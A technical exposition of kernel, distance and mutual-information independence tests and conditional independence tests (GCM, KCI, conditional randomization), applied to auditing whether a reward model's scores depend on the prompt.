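Statisticians developed a similar measure, distance covariance, that uses distances instead of similarities. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, write its sample version in the same form as HSIC, with distance matrices $A_{ij} = \|x_i-x_j\|$ and $B_{ij} = \|y_i-y_j\|$ in place of $K$ and $L$:

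$$\mathrm{dCov}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde A_{ij}\tilde B_{ij}$$

*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019) explains that, with ordinary Euclidean distance, the population distance covariance between variables with finite means is zero if and only if the variables are independent. Distance correlation, the measure for which Dette and Kroll developed their tests with a tolerance, is distance covariance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

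For some years the connection between the two measures was unclear. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, settled it by showing that a kernel generates a distance,

$$\rho(z,z') = k(z,z) + k(z',z') - 2k(z,z')$$

and that squared distance covariance is exactly four times HSIC when the distances come from the kernels in this way. In the four-row example, rows with different values are at distance 1, and $\mathrm{dCov}^2$ is 0.25. The kernel $k(z,z') = zz'$ generates this distance for values of 0 and 1, and with it HSIC is 0.0625.

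An auditor who chooses between HSIC and distance covariance is therefore only choosing a kernel. With matching kernels, the two measures rank shuffled datasets in the same order, so they give the same p-value in a permutation test. Sejdinovic and colleagues also found that other distances in the same family can give more powerful tests than the usual Euclidean distance.

### Mutual information

Mutual information compares the probability of each combination of values with what it would be under independence:

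$$I(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(X,Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)}\right]$$

Mutual information is zero if and only if the variables are independent. In the four-row example, the two combinations that occur are each twice as frequent as they would be under independence, so the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Mutual information does not require a kernel, and rescaling the scores does not change it.

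The formula requires probabilities, but a sample gives only rough estimates of them. In a log of $n$ rows where every prompt and every score occurs once, each observed pair has frequency $1/n$ and the product of the separate frequencies is $1/n^2$. The formula then gives $\ln n$, however prompts and scores are actually related. With 1,000 rows, the estimate would be 6.9 even for a reward model that assigns scores at random.

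A popular alternative, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), trains a neural network $f$ to give high values to real pairs and low values to shuffled ones. It maximizes a quantity that, with unlimited data, never exceeds the mutual information:

$$I(X,Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(X,Y)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{f(X,Y)}\big]$$

The average of exponentials in the second term can depend almost entirely on pairs too rare to appear in the sample. An event with probability $1/N$ has at least a 25% chance of not occurring in $N$ draws (McAllester and Stratos, 2018, *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*). A lower bound that holds with high confidence has to allow for such events.

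McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on every method that estimates a lower bound on mutual information from samples. Suppose that, for every distribution, a method returns a number no greater than the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then, given $N \ge 50$ samples from any distribution, that number is at most $2\ln N + 5$ with probability at least 96%. For 10,000 samples the limit is 23.4, and certifying a value of 100 would take about $4 \times 10^{20}$ samples. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the MINE paper's proof that its estimator needs far fewer samples. They suggest estimating mutual information as a difference of two entropies, which worked better in their experiments but guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound.

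This ceiling matters little for most context audits, because the mutual information between a score and a two-valued context can't exceed 0.69 nats, and an independence test only has to show that it is above zero. The ceiling matters more to an auditor who wants to certify how much a model's output reveals about the full text of a prompt.

### The permutation test

A sample HSIC of 0.25 means little by itself. The estimate above is never negative, so in a finite sample it is positive on average even for independent variables. A permutation test finds out how large it tends to be without dependence by breaking up the pairs in the log:

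1. Compute the statistic $T_0$ on the original rows.
2. Keep the contexts in place, shuffle the scores at random, and recompute the statistic.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are $B$ shuffled values $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
4. Compute the p-value below, and reject independence if it is at or below the chosen level.

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_0\}}{B+1}$$

With four rows, one can list every ordering instead of sampling. The scores 0, 0, 1, 1 have 24 orderings, four for each of the six distinct arrangements of zeros and ones. The arrangements 0011 and 1100 give an HSIC of 0.25, and the other four give 0. The arrangement 1100 counts as equally extreme because HSIC measures dependence in either direction. So 8 of the 24 orderings are at least as extreme as the data, which gives a p-value of 0.33. A perfect relation in four rows is therefore not enough to reject independence at the usual 5% level.

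With six rows split three and three, the labels can be arranged in 20 ways. Two of these separate the groups perfectly, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With eight rows split four and four, there are 70 arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. A better dependence measure can't lower these minimums, because swapping the labels "recipe" and "trivia" never changes a measure of general dependence.

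The test controls its Type I error because of exchangeability, which means that every reordering of the scores is as likely as the one in the log. This holds if the rows are independent draws from one process and the score is independent of the context. The original statistic is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ values. With 99 shuffles and no ties, it is among the top five of the 100 values with probability exactly 5%. The p-value formula counts ties against rejection, so ties can only lower the error rate.

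Rindt, Sejdinovic and Steinsaltz (2020), in *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC*, give this proof in full and note that it uses no property of HSIC, so the same guarantee holds for distance covariance, an estimate of mutual information or any other statistic, at any sample size. The 1 in the numerator of the p-value represents the original ordering. Without it, the p-value could be zero and the test would reject too often. Rindt and colleagues also prove that with characteristic kernels the power approaches 100% as the sample grows.

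In one of Rindt and colleagues' simulations, with 100 rows, power was nearly the same for every number of shuffles they tried. *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (2019) similarly reports acceptable precision with few shuffles. But more shuffles make the p-value more repeatable. Rindt and colleagues calculate that estimating a p-value of up to 0.10 to within 0.005 with 99% confidence takes about 23,000 shuffles.

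The guarantee depends on exchangeability. If a provider updates its reward model halfway through a log, just as users start asking different kinds of questions, prompts and scores will be related because both changed over time, even if neither version of the model uses the prompt.

### Applying the test to prompts

To use these tests on a reward model's log, an auditor can convert each prompt to a vector with an embedding model and apply a Gaussian kernel to the vectors. A poor embedding can hide a dependence, but it can't produce a false alarm, because if the reward gap is independent of the prompt, it is also independent of anything computed from the prompt alone. Thams and Lundborg (2026) make the same point about embedding the variables under test in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, but warn that it doesn't extend to a variable the test conditions on.

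*Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) states that if an embedding assigns different vectors to different prompts, a characteristic kernel on the vectors is also characteristic for the prompts, so using the embedding loses nothing in principle. In practice, an embedding may place a question about additive color models and the same question about subtractive ones so close together that only a very large sample would reveal a difference in their reward gaps. Reddi and colleagues showed that power also tends to fall as the number of dimensions grows.

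The bandwidth strongly affects the test. If it is far too small, each prompt is similar only to itself, every shuffle gives the same HSIC, and the p-value is 1. If it is far too large, all prompts are almost equally similar, and the small differences left after centering behave like a linear kernel. The usual compromise is the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of prompts. Reddi and colleagues note that this heuristic has no firm theoretical basis. In their simulations of a closely related test, it gave the highest power for one family of distributions, but much larger bandwidths did better for another.

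The median heuristic doesn't affect the Type I error, since shuffling the scores leaves the distances between prompts unchanged. Trying several bandwidths and reporting the smallest p-value raises the error, so a test that combines several bandwidths has to use a stricter significance level for each. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) uses part of the data to learn a representation that makes the dependence easier to detect and runs the permutation test on the rest, which keeps the test exact.

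Gretton and colleagues showed early on that the approach can work on text. They paired five-line English extracts from Canadian parliamentary debates with either their French translations or random French extracts on the same topic, so that a simple vocabulary check would not reveal the mismatched pairs. With only ten pairs and the kernel based on ten-character strings, the permutation test detected the dependence in all 300 repetitions for each of three topics. It rejected independence for 5% to 9% of the mismatched samples, against a nominal 5%. A kernel that compared only word counts missed the dependence 9% to 20% of the time. A faster method, which approximates the null distribution with a formula instead of shuffling, almost never detected the dependence with ten pairs, and Gretton and colleagues recommend permutation for text.

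A translation is an unusually strong form of dependence, though, and the relation between a prompt and a reward is usually much weaker.

### Which reward gap to use

For the other variable, the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt is a better choice than the raw score, because any offset the prompt adds to both scores cancels. The auditor still has to decide which response to subtract from which. Suppose four prompts ask for a long answer and four ask for a short one, and each prompt has one long and one short response. One reward model gives 1 to the response of the requested length and 0 to the other. A second model always gives 1 to the long response and 0 to the short one.

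| Definition of the gap | Model that follows the request | Model that always prefers long |
|---|---|---|
| Longer minus shorter | 1 for long requests, -1 for short (p = 0.03) | Always 1 (p = 1) |
| Chosen minus rejected | Always 1 (p = 1) | 1 for long requests, -1 for short (p = 0.03) |

Subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, as the training loss does, gives the wrong result for both models. The annotators read the prompts, so their labels add information about the prompt to the gap even when the model ignores the prompt. Randomizing the order of the responses removes that information, but it also makes both models' gaps 1 or -1 at random for every prompt, so the models can't be told apart. An auditor should therefore choose the order of subtraction by a property of the responses themselves, such as length.

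### Several responses to one prompt

Logs often contain several gaps for each prompt. Four responses give six pairwise gaps, and if one response has an unusually high score, the three gaps that involve it will be large even if the model ignores the prompt. Because the gaps share responses, an auditor can't treat them as six independent observations.

In the four-row example, copying each row ten times gives each of the four prompts ten identical scores but adds no information. Yet if an auditor shuffles all 40 rows individually, only two of about 138 billion arrangements are as extreme as the data, and the p-value drops from 0.33 to about one in 70 billion. The shuffling separates scores that belong together, so the shuffled datasets no longer resemble data generated under the null hypothesis. In less extreme simulations, *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data*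 (2020) also finds that standard tests that ignore such clusters reject true null hypotheses too often, and that a permutation scheme that accounts for them brings the error rate close to 5%.

The solution is to keep each prompt's gaps together as a block and shuffle whole blocks among prompts. In the copied example, this restores the p-value of 0.33. However, blocks of different sizes are not interchangeable. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) allows exchanges only between clusters of the same size, and notes that this can leave few permutations. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) offers shuffling within each cell as an alternative for unequal sizes, but that doesn't help here because a gap moved within its block keeps the same prompt. The simplest approach is to draw the same number of responses for every prompt, or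 to use one gap per prompt.

Near-duplicate prompts, such as many requests from one template, may need the same treatment. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of distinct prompts or templates than to the number of scores, and more responses to the same prompts add little power.

### Prompt or response?

Even a test that meets all these conditions can show only that the score or gap is related to the prompt, not that the reward model used the prompt. People and language models write responses for particular prompts, so almost any feature of a response will vary with its prompt.

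The length-scoring model from the earlier example never reads its prompt, but it scores recipes higher because they are longer. With the same-or-different kernel, the population HSIC between prompt type and score is 0.058, and the mutual information is 0.12. A permutation test on 100 responses, 50 of each type, would correctly reject independence more than 99% of the time.

Reward gaps don't remove this problem, even if the auditor always subtracts the shorter response's score from the longer one's. If a model awards one point per 100 words, a 500-word recipe beats a 200-word one by 3 points, while a 25-word trivia answer beats a 5-word one by 0.2. Subtraction cancels anything both responses share, but how much they differ also depends on what the user asked for.

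An auditor with only recorded data needs a test of conditional independence, such as KCI, to account for the responses. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) takes this approach with human ratings of assistant replies, testing whether the ratings vary with the text after adjusting for length and other recorded features.

With query access, the auditor can instead randomly assign prompts to response pairs and score the pairs again. If the model's preferences don't depend on the prompt, the gaps will be independent of it, so a rejection is evidence that the prompt affects the gap. If the auditor scores each pair under both its own prompt and a substitute, the test can randomly flip the signs of the differences instead of shuffling prompts. Failing to reject is still ambiguous, because the prompt's effects on different response pairs can cancel out, as they do when the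 responses are in random order.

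## Theory: tests of conditional independence

An auditor who has only a log needs to test whether prompts and reward gaps are still related after adjusting for the responses. Let $A$ be the reward gap (or the score), $B$ the context, and $C$ recorded features of the responses, such as their lengths. The null hypothesis is that $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$.

Conditional independence is easy to test if $C$ has only a few values. For example, an auditor might have a log of 100 scores from the invented length-scoring model, with 50 long responses (40 of them recipes) and 50 short ones (10 of them recipes). The auditor shuffles the scores within each length group. The long responses keep their 45 high scores in any order, so recipes outscore trivia answers by about as much in the shuffled logs as in the real one, and the p-value is large. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal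 Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test. The test is valid because the null hypothesis is ordinary independence within a group that shares one value of $C$.

### Why a continuous variable is harder

Most useful descriptions of a response are too complex for shuffling within groups that share a value of $C$. If $C$ is an embedding vector or a precise measurement, each value occurs once, so every group has one member and there is nothing to shuffle. Discrete features soon cause the same problem, since ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups.

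One remedy is to sort the values of $C$ into bins and shuffle within each bin, but this no longer guarantees the Type I error rate. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) explains that independence at each exact value of $C$ does not imply independence within a range of values. Suppose a reward model gives one point per 100 words, and one bin covers responses of 200 to 600 words. If the recipes in that bin average 450 words and the trivia answers 250, the recipes score 2 points higher on average. Shuffling within the bin removes this difference, so the real log looks unusual compared with the shuffled ones and the test rejects a true null. Narrower bins reduce the error but leave fewer rows to shuffle.

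Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, tried a kernel test that shuffles within clusters of similar values, using samples of 200 and 400 rows. Its Type I error rate was clearly too high even with one conditioning variable. With more than three, it almost never detected a real dependence.

### Shah and Peters's theorem

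Shah and Peters prove that no test avoids this difficulty in general. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are continuous variables with a joint probability density. Let $\mathcal{P}_0$ be the set of all such distributions for which $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$, and let $\mathcal{Q}_0$ be the set of all the others. Then for every sample size, every level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and every test,

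$$\text{if } \Pr_P(\text{reject}) \le \alpha \text{ for all } P \in \mathcal{P}_0, \quad \text{then } \Pr_Q(\text{reject}) \le \alpha \text{ for all } Q \in \mathcal{Q}_0.$$

At the 5% level, a valid test therefore has no more power against any alternative than rejecting at random 5% of the time. This holds even if all the variables are bounded, and only $C$ has to be continuous. Larger samples don't help. If a test's worst-case Type I error rate approaches 5% as the sample grows, its power against any fixed alternative can't converge to more than 5%.

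An example from He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, shows why. Draw $C$, $A'$ and $B'$ independently from a standard normal distribution, let $C_{30}$ be the thirtieth decimal digit of $C$, and set

$$A = C_{30} + A', \qquad B = C_{30} + B'.$$

$A$ and $B$ both contain the thirtieth decimal digit of $C$ plus independent noise. Their correlation is about 0.89 because the digit varies much more than the noise, but they are conditionally independent given $C$, since $C$ determines the digit. In a second process, $A$ and $B$ share a random digit unrelated to $C$, so they are conditionally dependent. Telling the two processes apart requires the thirtieth decimal place of $C$, but ordinary computer arithmetic stores only about 16 significant digits. A test that detects the dependence in the second process will therefore also reject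 the true null hypothesis in the first.

Shah and Peters apply this trick to every alternative. Given any distribution with conditional dependence, they round one of the two variables and write its digits at the far end of the expansion of $C$. This changes $C$ by a tiny amount, but $C$ now determines the rounded variable, so the new distribution (after adding a little noise to make it continuous) satisfies the null. Its samples can be made arbitrarily close to samples from the original. An auditor who knew which digit to inspect could recognize one such construction, but a test has only one rejection rule, and the digits can be hidden in infinitely many places.

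Conditional tests can still be useful despite the theorem, but each is only as reliable as its assumption about how the data vary with $C$. The theorem doesn't strictly cover text, because text is discrete. But when nearly every response is unique, an auditor has to make the same kind of assumption, namely that similar responses would have had similar prompts and similar reward gaps.

### Residuals and the generalized covariance measure

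Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumption is fairly easy to judge. For numerical $A$ and $B$, it has four steps:

1. Fit one regression that predicts $A$ from $C$ and another that predicts $B$ from $C$.
2. Subtract the predictions from the actual values to get two residuals for each row.
3. Multiply the two residuals to get one product $R_i$ per row.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error, and compare the result with a standard normal distribution.

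They call the resulting statistic the generalized covariance measure (GCM):

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}, \qquad R_i = \big(a_i - \hat a(c_i)\big)\big(b_i - \hat b(c_i)\big)$$

In the length-scoring log, let $B$ be 1 for recipes and 0 for trivia, and let $A$ be 1 for a high score and 0 for a low one. Their covariance is 0.12. For a long response, the best predictions are 0.8 for $B$ and 0.9 for $A$. A long recipe with a high score has residuals of 0.2 and 0.1, with a product of 0.02. The rare long trivia answer with a low score has residuals of -0.8 and -0.9, with a product of 0.72. The products average exactly zero over all 100 rows.

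Any regression method will do if it is accurate enough. Shah and Peters require the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than $1/n$, which holds if each error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. This condition is mild by the standards of the field, because an accurate regression for one variable can compensate for an inaccurate regression for the other.

Replacing this test with a test of full independence between the residuals, such as HSIC, can lead to false rejections even when the regressions are perfect. In Shah and Peters's counterexample, $A = C \cdot N_A$ and $B = C \cdot N_B$, where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are independent noise. $A$ and $B$ have mean zero at every value of $C$, so the residuals are just $A$ and $B$. Both residuals tend to be large when $C$ is far from zero, so an independence test will reject even though $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$.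 In a log, the same would happen if longer responses made both the reward gap and the prompt harder to predict.

### KCI

GCM can detect only a linear relation between the residuals, and only if it doesn't average out over $C$. The kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, removes both limits. In He and colleagues' formulation, $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$ exactly when

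$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w(C)\,\big(f(A)-\mathbb{E}[f(A)\mid C]\big)\,\big(g(B)-\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid C]\big)\Big]=0$$

for all functions $f$, $g$ and $w$ with finite variance. The functions $f$ and $g$ pick out features of the two variables, such as whether a reward gap is large in either direction, and $w$ gives more weight to some values of $C$ than to others. Nobody can check every function separately, but kernels make it possible to check a very large family at once:

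1. Represent $A$ and $B$ by the feature vectors of their kernels.
2. Predict both feature vectors from $C$. The usual method is kernel ridge regression, which combines the feature vectors of rows with similar values of $C$.
3. Subtract the predictions to get residual vectors $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde b_i$.
4. For every pair of rows, multiply the similarity of their $A$ residuals, the similarity of their $B$ residuals and the similarity of their $C$ values, then average the products.

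$$\mathrm{KCI}_n = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k_C(c_i,c_j)\,\langle \tilde a_i,\tilde a_j\rangle\,\langle \tilde b_i,\tilde b_j\rangle$$

As with HSIC, the calculation uses only similarity matrices. If $\tilde K_A$ and $\tilde K_C$ are the centered similarity matrices for $A$ and $C$, the matrix of residual similarities for $A$ is $Q\tilde K_A Q$, where $Q = \varepsilon(\tilde K_C + \varepsilon I)^{-1}$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that controls how closely the regression fits. With suitable kernels, such as Gaussian ones, and perfect predictions, the population value of KCI is zero if and only if $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$.

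He et al. show that GCM is nearly a special case of KCI. If $A$ and $B$ are numbers with linear kernels, each term in KCI's sum becomes $k_C(c_i,c_j)\,R_iR_j$, where $R_i$ is the residual product from GCM. If $k_C$ is also 1 for every pair, the average over pairs is roughly the square of the average residual product. GCM divides the signed average product by its standard error, while KCI uses its square. If $k_C$ is instead large only for nearby values of $C$, KCI is large when rows with similar $C$ have residual products of the same sign, even if the sign differs between regions of $C$.

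The auditor still needs a threshold for rejection, and exact shuffling isn't available. Zhang et al. derived an approximate null distribution, a weighted sum of squared normal variables. In their simulations with 200 and 400 rows and up to five conditioning variables, Type I error rates were very close to the nominal level, but power fell as they added conditioning variables. A more recent option, the wild bootstrap, repeatedly gives each row a random sign, multiplies each pair's term by the signs of its two rows and recomputes the sum. He et al. also report a gap in the original proof of the null distribution, which Zhang et al. acknowledged. The proof works for the true conditional means but doesn't clearly extend to means estimated by regression.

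### Regression error as a source of false positives

That gap concerns the step where KCI goes wrong in practice. KCI is known for reporting too many dependencies, and a dependence hidden in a remote digit is an unlikely explanation. He et al. trace the problem to the regressions. They show that an auditor who knew the true conditional means could build a KCI test with a guaranteed Type I error rate at any sample size, and with power approaching 100% as the sample grows. Knowing the conditional means rules out most of the null distributions that Shah and Peters's theorem covers, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem. It implies that, for kernel tests, the whole difficulty is estimating those means.

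Suppose the two regressions have errors $\Delta_A(C)$ and $\Delta_B(C)$. Each residual then contains the true noise minus the error. If the null is true and the auditor fitted the regressions on separate data, the noise terms cancel on average, but the product of the errors remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid C\big] = \Delta_A(C)\,\Delta_B(C)$$

The test can't distinguish this product of regression errors from a real conditional covariance. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) explains why the product tends to increase KCI. Regression errors usually vary smoothly, so two rows with similar $C$ will have similar errors for $A$ and for $B$. Each such pair then adds a positive term to the sum, and these terms don't average out.

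Small regression errors can make GCM reject too often. Suppose the noise in $A$ and in $B$ has a standard deviation of 1, and both regressions are off by 0.1, too high on the same rows and too low on the same rows. The average residual product is then 0.01 instead of 0. With 10,000 rows, this equals one standard error, and a test at the 5% level rejects about 17% of the time. With 100,000 rows, it rejects about 89% of the time. More data make the test worse here because the rejection threshold for the average shrinks while the regression error stays the same.

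For KCI, He and colleagues find that the bias has to shrink faster than $1/n$ as the number $n$ of test rows grows. The error of kernel regression shrinks slowly by comparison. In the best case that Pogodin and colleagues cite, it falls with the fourth root of the number of training rows, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They conclude that the regressions need orders of magnitude more data than the final test. Their modification, SplitKCI, reduces the bias by fitting regressions on separate parts of the data.

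He and colleagues measured the problem in a simulation with three conditioning variables, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. $A$ was the cosine of one of them plus noise, and $B$ was the exponential of one of them plus noise. They fit the regressions on 200 rows, ran the test on 200 rows at a nominal level of 0.05, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

| Design | Type I error | Missed dependence (Type II error) |
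|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ depend on the same variable | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| $A$ and $B$ depend on different variables | 0.10 | 0.08 |

When $A$ and $B$ depend on the same variable, both regressions tend to be wrong at the same values of that variable, so their errors look like a shared signal. With only 100 repetitions, the 95% confidence interval for 0.21 is roughly 0.13 to 0.30, which is well above the nominal level. The interval for 0.10 is about 0.05 to 0.18, so the excess in the second design is less certain.

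Reward-model logs will often resemble the first design. Length and format help to predict both what the user asked for and the reward gap. If both regressions are too smooth to fit very long responses, their residuals will be related for those responses even if the reward does not depend on the prompt.

The same sensitivity appears in real data. He and colleagues reran another group's experiment on face photographs, which tested whether a region of the face carries information about age beyond what the rest of the face shows. With a network pretrained on a large image collection, the p-values stayed above 5%, which suggested that the masked regions weren't essential. When they trained the same network from scratch on the same photographs, it predicted age less accurately and the p-values fell for every region.

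An auditor can use simulation to check whether the test rejects a true null too often. The auditor keeps the real $B$ and $C$, replaces each $A$ with its predicted value plus fresh random noise, and reruns the whole procedure, including the regressions. The null is true in these artificial logs, so if the test rejects far more than 5% of them, a rejection on the real log is weak evidence against the null. A rate near 5% is less informative, because the artificial $A$ follows a curve that the regression could fit.

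### Choosing the kernel for the conditioning variable

Much of KCI's power depends on $k_C$, a choice that earlier work had treated as a by-product of the regressions. He and colleagues demonstrate this with an example in which $C$ is a standard normal variable and

$$A = \cos(C) + 0.1\,r_A, \qquad B = \exp(C) + 0.1\,r_B.$$

The noise terms $r_A$ and $r_B$ have a correlation of $\sin(\beta C)$, which is positive for some values of $C$ and negative for others. Because $C$ is symmetric around zero, the correlation averages exactly zero, so GCM can't detect the dependence at any sample size. The equivalent in an audit would be a reward model that favors the longer response more strongly for recipes than for trivia when both responses are long, but less strongly when both are short.

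KCI can detect this if $k_C$ has a suitable bandwidth. For the kernel $\exp(-(c-c')^2/2\ell^2)$, He and colleagues derive the population value, where $\tau = 0.1$ is the scale of the noise:

$$\mathrm{KCI} = \frac{\tau^4}{2}\,e^{-\beta^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ell^2}{\ell^2+2}}\,\Big(e^{2\beta^2/(\ell^2+2)}-1\Big)$$

With $\beta = 2$, the value at $\ell = 0.5$ is about three times the value at $\ell = 0.1$ and 34 times the value at $\ell = 5$. A bandwidth that is too large mixes regions with opposite correlations, and one that is too small leaves hardly any pairs of rows to compare. The best bandwidth depends on how quickly the correlation changes with $C$, which may be unrelated to how quickly the averages of $A$ and $B$ change. A test that reuses the regression kernel, as earlier versions did, can therefore miss the dependence. In a simulation with $\beta = 3$ and 200 test rows, KCI with a standard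 kernel usually failed to detect it.

He and colleagues instead choose the bandwidth that maximizes the ratio of the estimated KCI to its standard deviation, which approximately maximizes power. They choose it on the training data and run the test on separate data. In the same simulation, this version missed the dependence much less often.

However, searching for a powerful kernel can also increase false positives. When the null is true, the only pattern the search can find comes from regression errors, so it may pick the bandwidth that makes those errors most visible. Testing on separate data doesn't prevent this, because the auditor subtracts predictions from the same faulty regressions and the same pattern reappears. With 200 training rows, He and colleagues found a range of bandwidths for which Type I error rose sharply, and the search tended to choose from that range. With 1,000 training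 rows, the error rate stayed under control at every bandwidth. But in the design where $A$ and $B$ shared a variable, the search slightly lowered the error rate, probably because it learned to ignore the two irrelevant variables.

An ordinary independence test avoids this risk because shuffling gives the correct threshold for any kernel. Conditional tests need another source of valid comparison data.

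### Assuming the distribution of the context

One such source is knowledge of how the context is distributed given everything else. Candès and colleagues built the conditional randomization test on this assumption in *Panning for Gold* (2016). Let $q(b \mid c)$ be the probability of context $b$ given $C = c$. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures the relation between $A$ and $B$, and compute its value $T_0$ on the log.
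2. For each row $i$, draw a new context from $q(\cdot \mid c_i)$ without using $a_i$. Leave $a_i$ and $c_i$ unchanged.
3. Compute $T$ on the new dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $K$ simulated values $T_1, \dots, T_K$.
5. Compute the p-value from the rank of $T_0$ among the simulated values, as in a permutation test.

Under the null, $A$ adds no information about $B$ once $C$ is known, so the real contexts are also draws from $q(\cdot \mid c_i)$. The real dataset is then exchangeable with the simulated ones, so the p-value is valid for any statistic and any sample size. The test requires no assumption about how $A$ depends on $C$. Fixing $q$ excludes the distributions in which $C$ contains a hidden encoding of the context, so Shah and Peters's theorem doesn't apply.

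To simulate versions of the length-scoring log, the auditor relabels each long response as a recipe with probability 0.8 and each short one with probability 0.2. Recipes outscore trivia by about 48 percentage points in both the simulated logs and the real one, so the test does not reject.

The assumption is often more realistic than it sounds. In the genetic studies that motivated the method, researchers have few records of who developed a disease but enough genomes to model their distribution well. An auditor may likewise have only a small log of scores but millions of prompts and responses from other sources. If the people who collected the data assigned contexts at random, for example by giving a robot a randomly chosen instruction in each scene, the distribution of contexts is known exactly.

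A wrong distribution can make the test reject far too often. If the auditor in the example uses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, recipes outscore trivia by only about 32 points in the simulated logs. With 1,000 rows, the standard deviation of that difference is about 3 points, so the real difference of 48 looks extreme and the test nearly always rejects. *Learning to Increase the Power of Conditional Randomization Tests* (2022) notes that poor simulated features can invalidate these tests, but reports that error rates often stay under control in practice, even with a simple Gaussian approximation.

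The conditional permutation test of Berrett and colleagues is less sensitive to such errors. It reassigns the contexts already in the log instead of drawing new ones, and it gives each reassignment $\pi$ a probability proportional to

$$\prod_i q\big(b_{\pi(i)} \mid c_i\big)$$

For a log with one long recipe and one short trivia answer, keeping the labels in place has weight 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and swapping them has weight 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The test therefore keeps them in place 94% of the time, compared with 50% for an ordinary permutation test. Berrett and colleagues prove that, for the least favorable statistic, an error in $q$ inflates this test's Type I error rate no more than that of the conditional randomization test.

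Both tests require a lot of computation if calculating $T$ involves fitting a model to each simulated dataset. The holdout randomization test, from Tansey and colleagues, avoids this by fitting one predictive model on part of the data. It then measures the same model's loss on the rest, first with the real contexts and then with redrawn ones.

The conditional predictive impact, which Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, developed, also keeps the model fixed but needs only one simulated context per row. It is the average increase in loss when the simulated context replaces the real one:

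$$\mathrm{CPI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f;\, a_i, \tilde b_i, c_i\big) - L\big(f;\, a_i, b_i, c_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $L$ its loss in predicting $a_i$, and $\tilde b_i$ the simulated context. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average is above zero. This gives an effect size with a confidence interval as well as a p-value, so an auditor can compare the effect size with a tolerance.

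### What changes when the auditor can query the reward model

With query access, the auditor doesn't have to estimate how prompts are distributed, because the auditor can assign them. The conditional randomization test becomes an experiment:

1. Choose a set of response pairs and a generator, meaning any random procedure that produces a prompt for a given pair.
2. Draw a prompt for each pair, score both responses under it, and record the reward gap.
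3. Compute a statistic that relates the drawn prompts to the gaps.
4. Draw new prompts from the same generator, keep the recorded gaps, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this $K$ times and calculate the p-value as before.

The auditor knows $q$ exactly here, so the Type I error rate is correct even if the prompts are absurd. The auditor can also condition on the complete text of both responses instead of a summary, which a typical log doesn't allow.

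For a deterministic reward model, the p-value adds little, and the effect size, which depends on the generator, matters more. The p-value is more useful for a policy that samples its actions.

This experiment can show that the prompt affects preferences, but not that it improves them. Testing for improvement requires the annotators' choices. In this version, $A$ is the annotator's choice, $B$ is the prompt, and $C$ is the two responses. The auditor computes the average Bradley-Terry loss of the fixed reward model from the holdout test, first with the real prompts and then with redrawn ones, keeping the original choices as the correct answers. The p-value is based on how often the redrawn prompts give a loss at least as low as the real ones.

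A reward model that ignores its prompt, or only adds an offset that depends on the prompt alone, has the same loss on every redraw, so its p-value is 1. Model C from the earlier example has a loss of 0.13 under its own prompt and 2.13 under the second prompt. It therefore contributes 2 to the conditional predictive impact, while Models A and B contribute 0. With 400 response pairs and 99 redraws, the randomization test takes 80,000 reward evaluations, and the conditional predictive impact takes 1,600.

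This test needs the annotators' choices. Suppose the auditor instead measures the reward gap between the longer and the shorter response, and ranks the gap under the real prompt among the gaps under redrawn prompts. If the generator is perfect, the real prompt is just one more draw from it, so its gap is equally likely to take any rank, even if the reward model depends on the prompt exactly as it should. A consistently extreme rank would therefore be evidence of a flaw in the generator and wouldn't show anything about the reward model.

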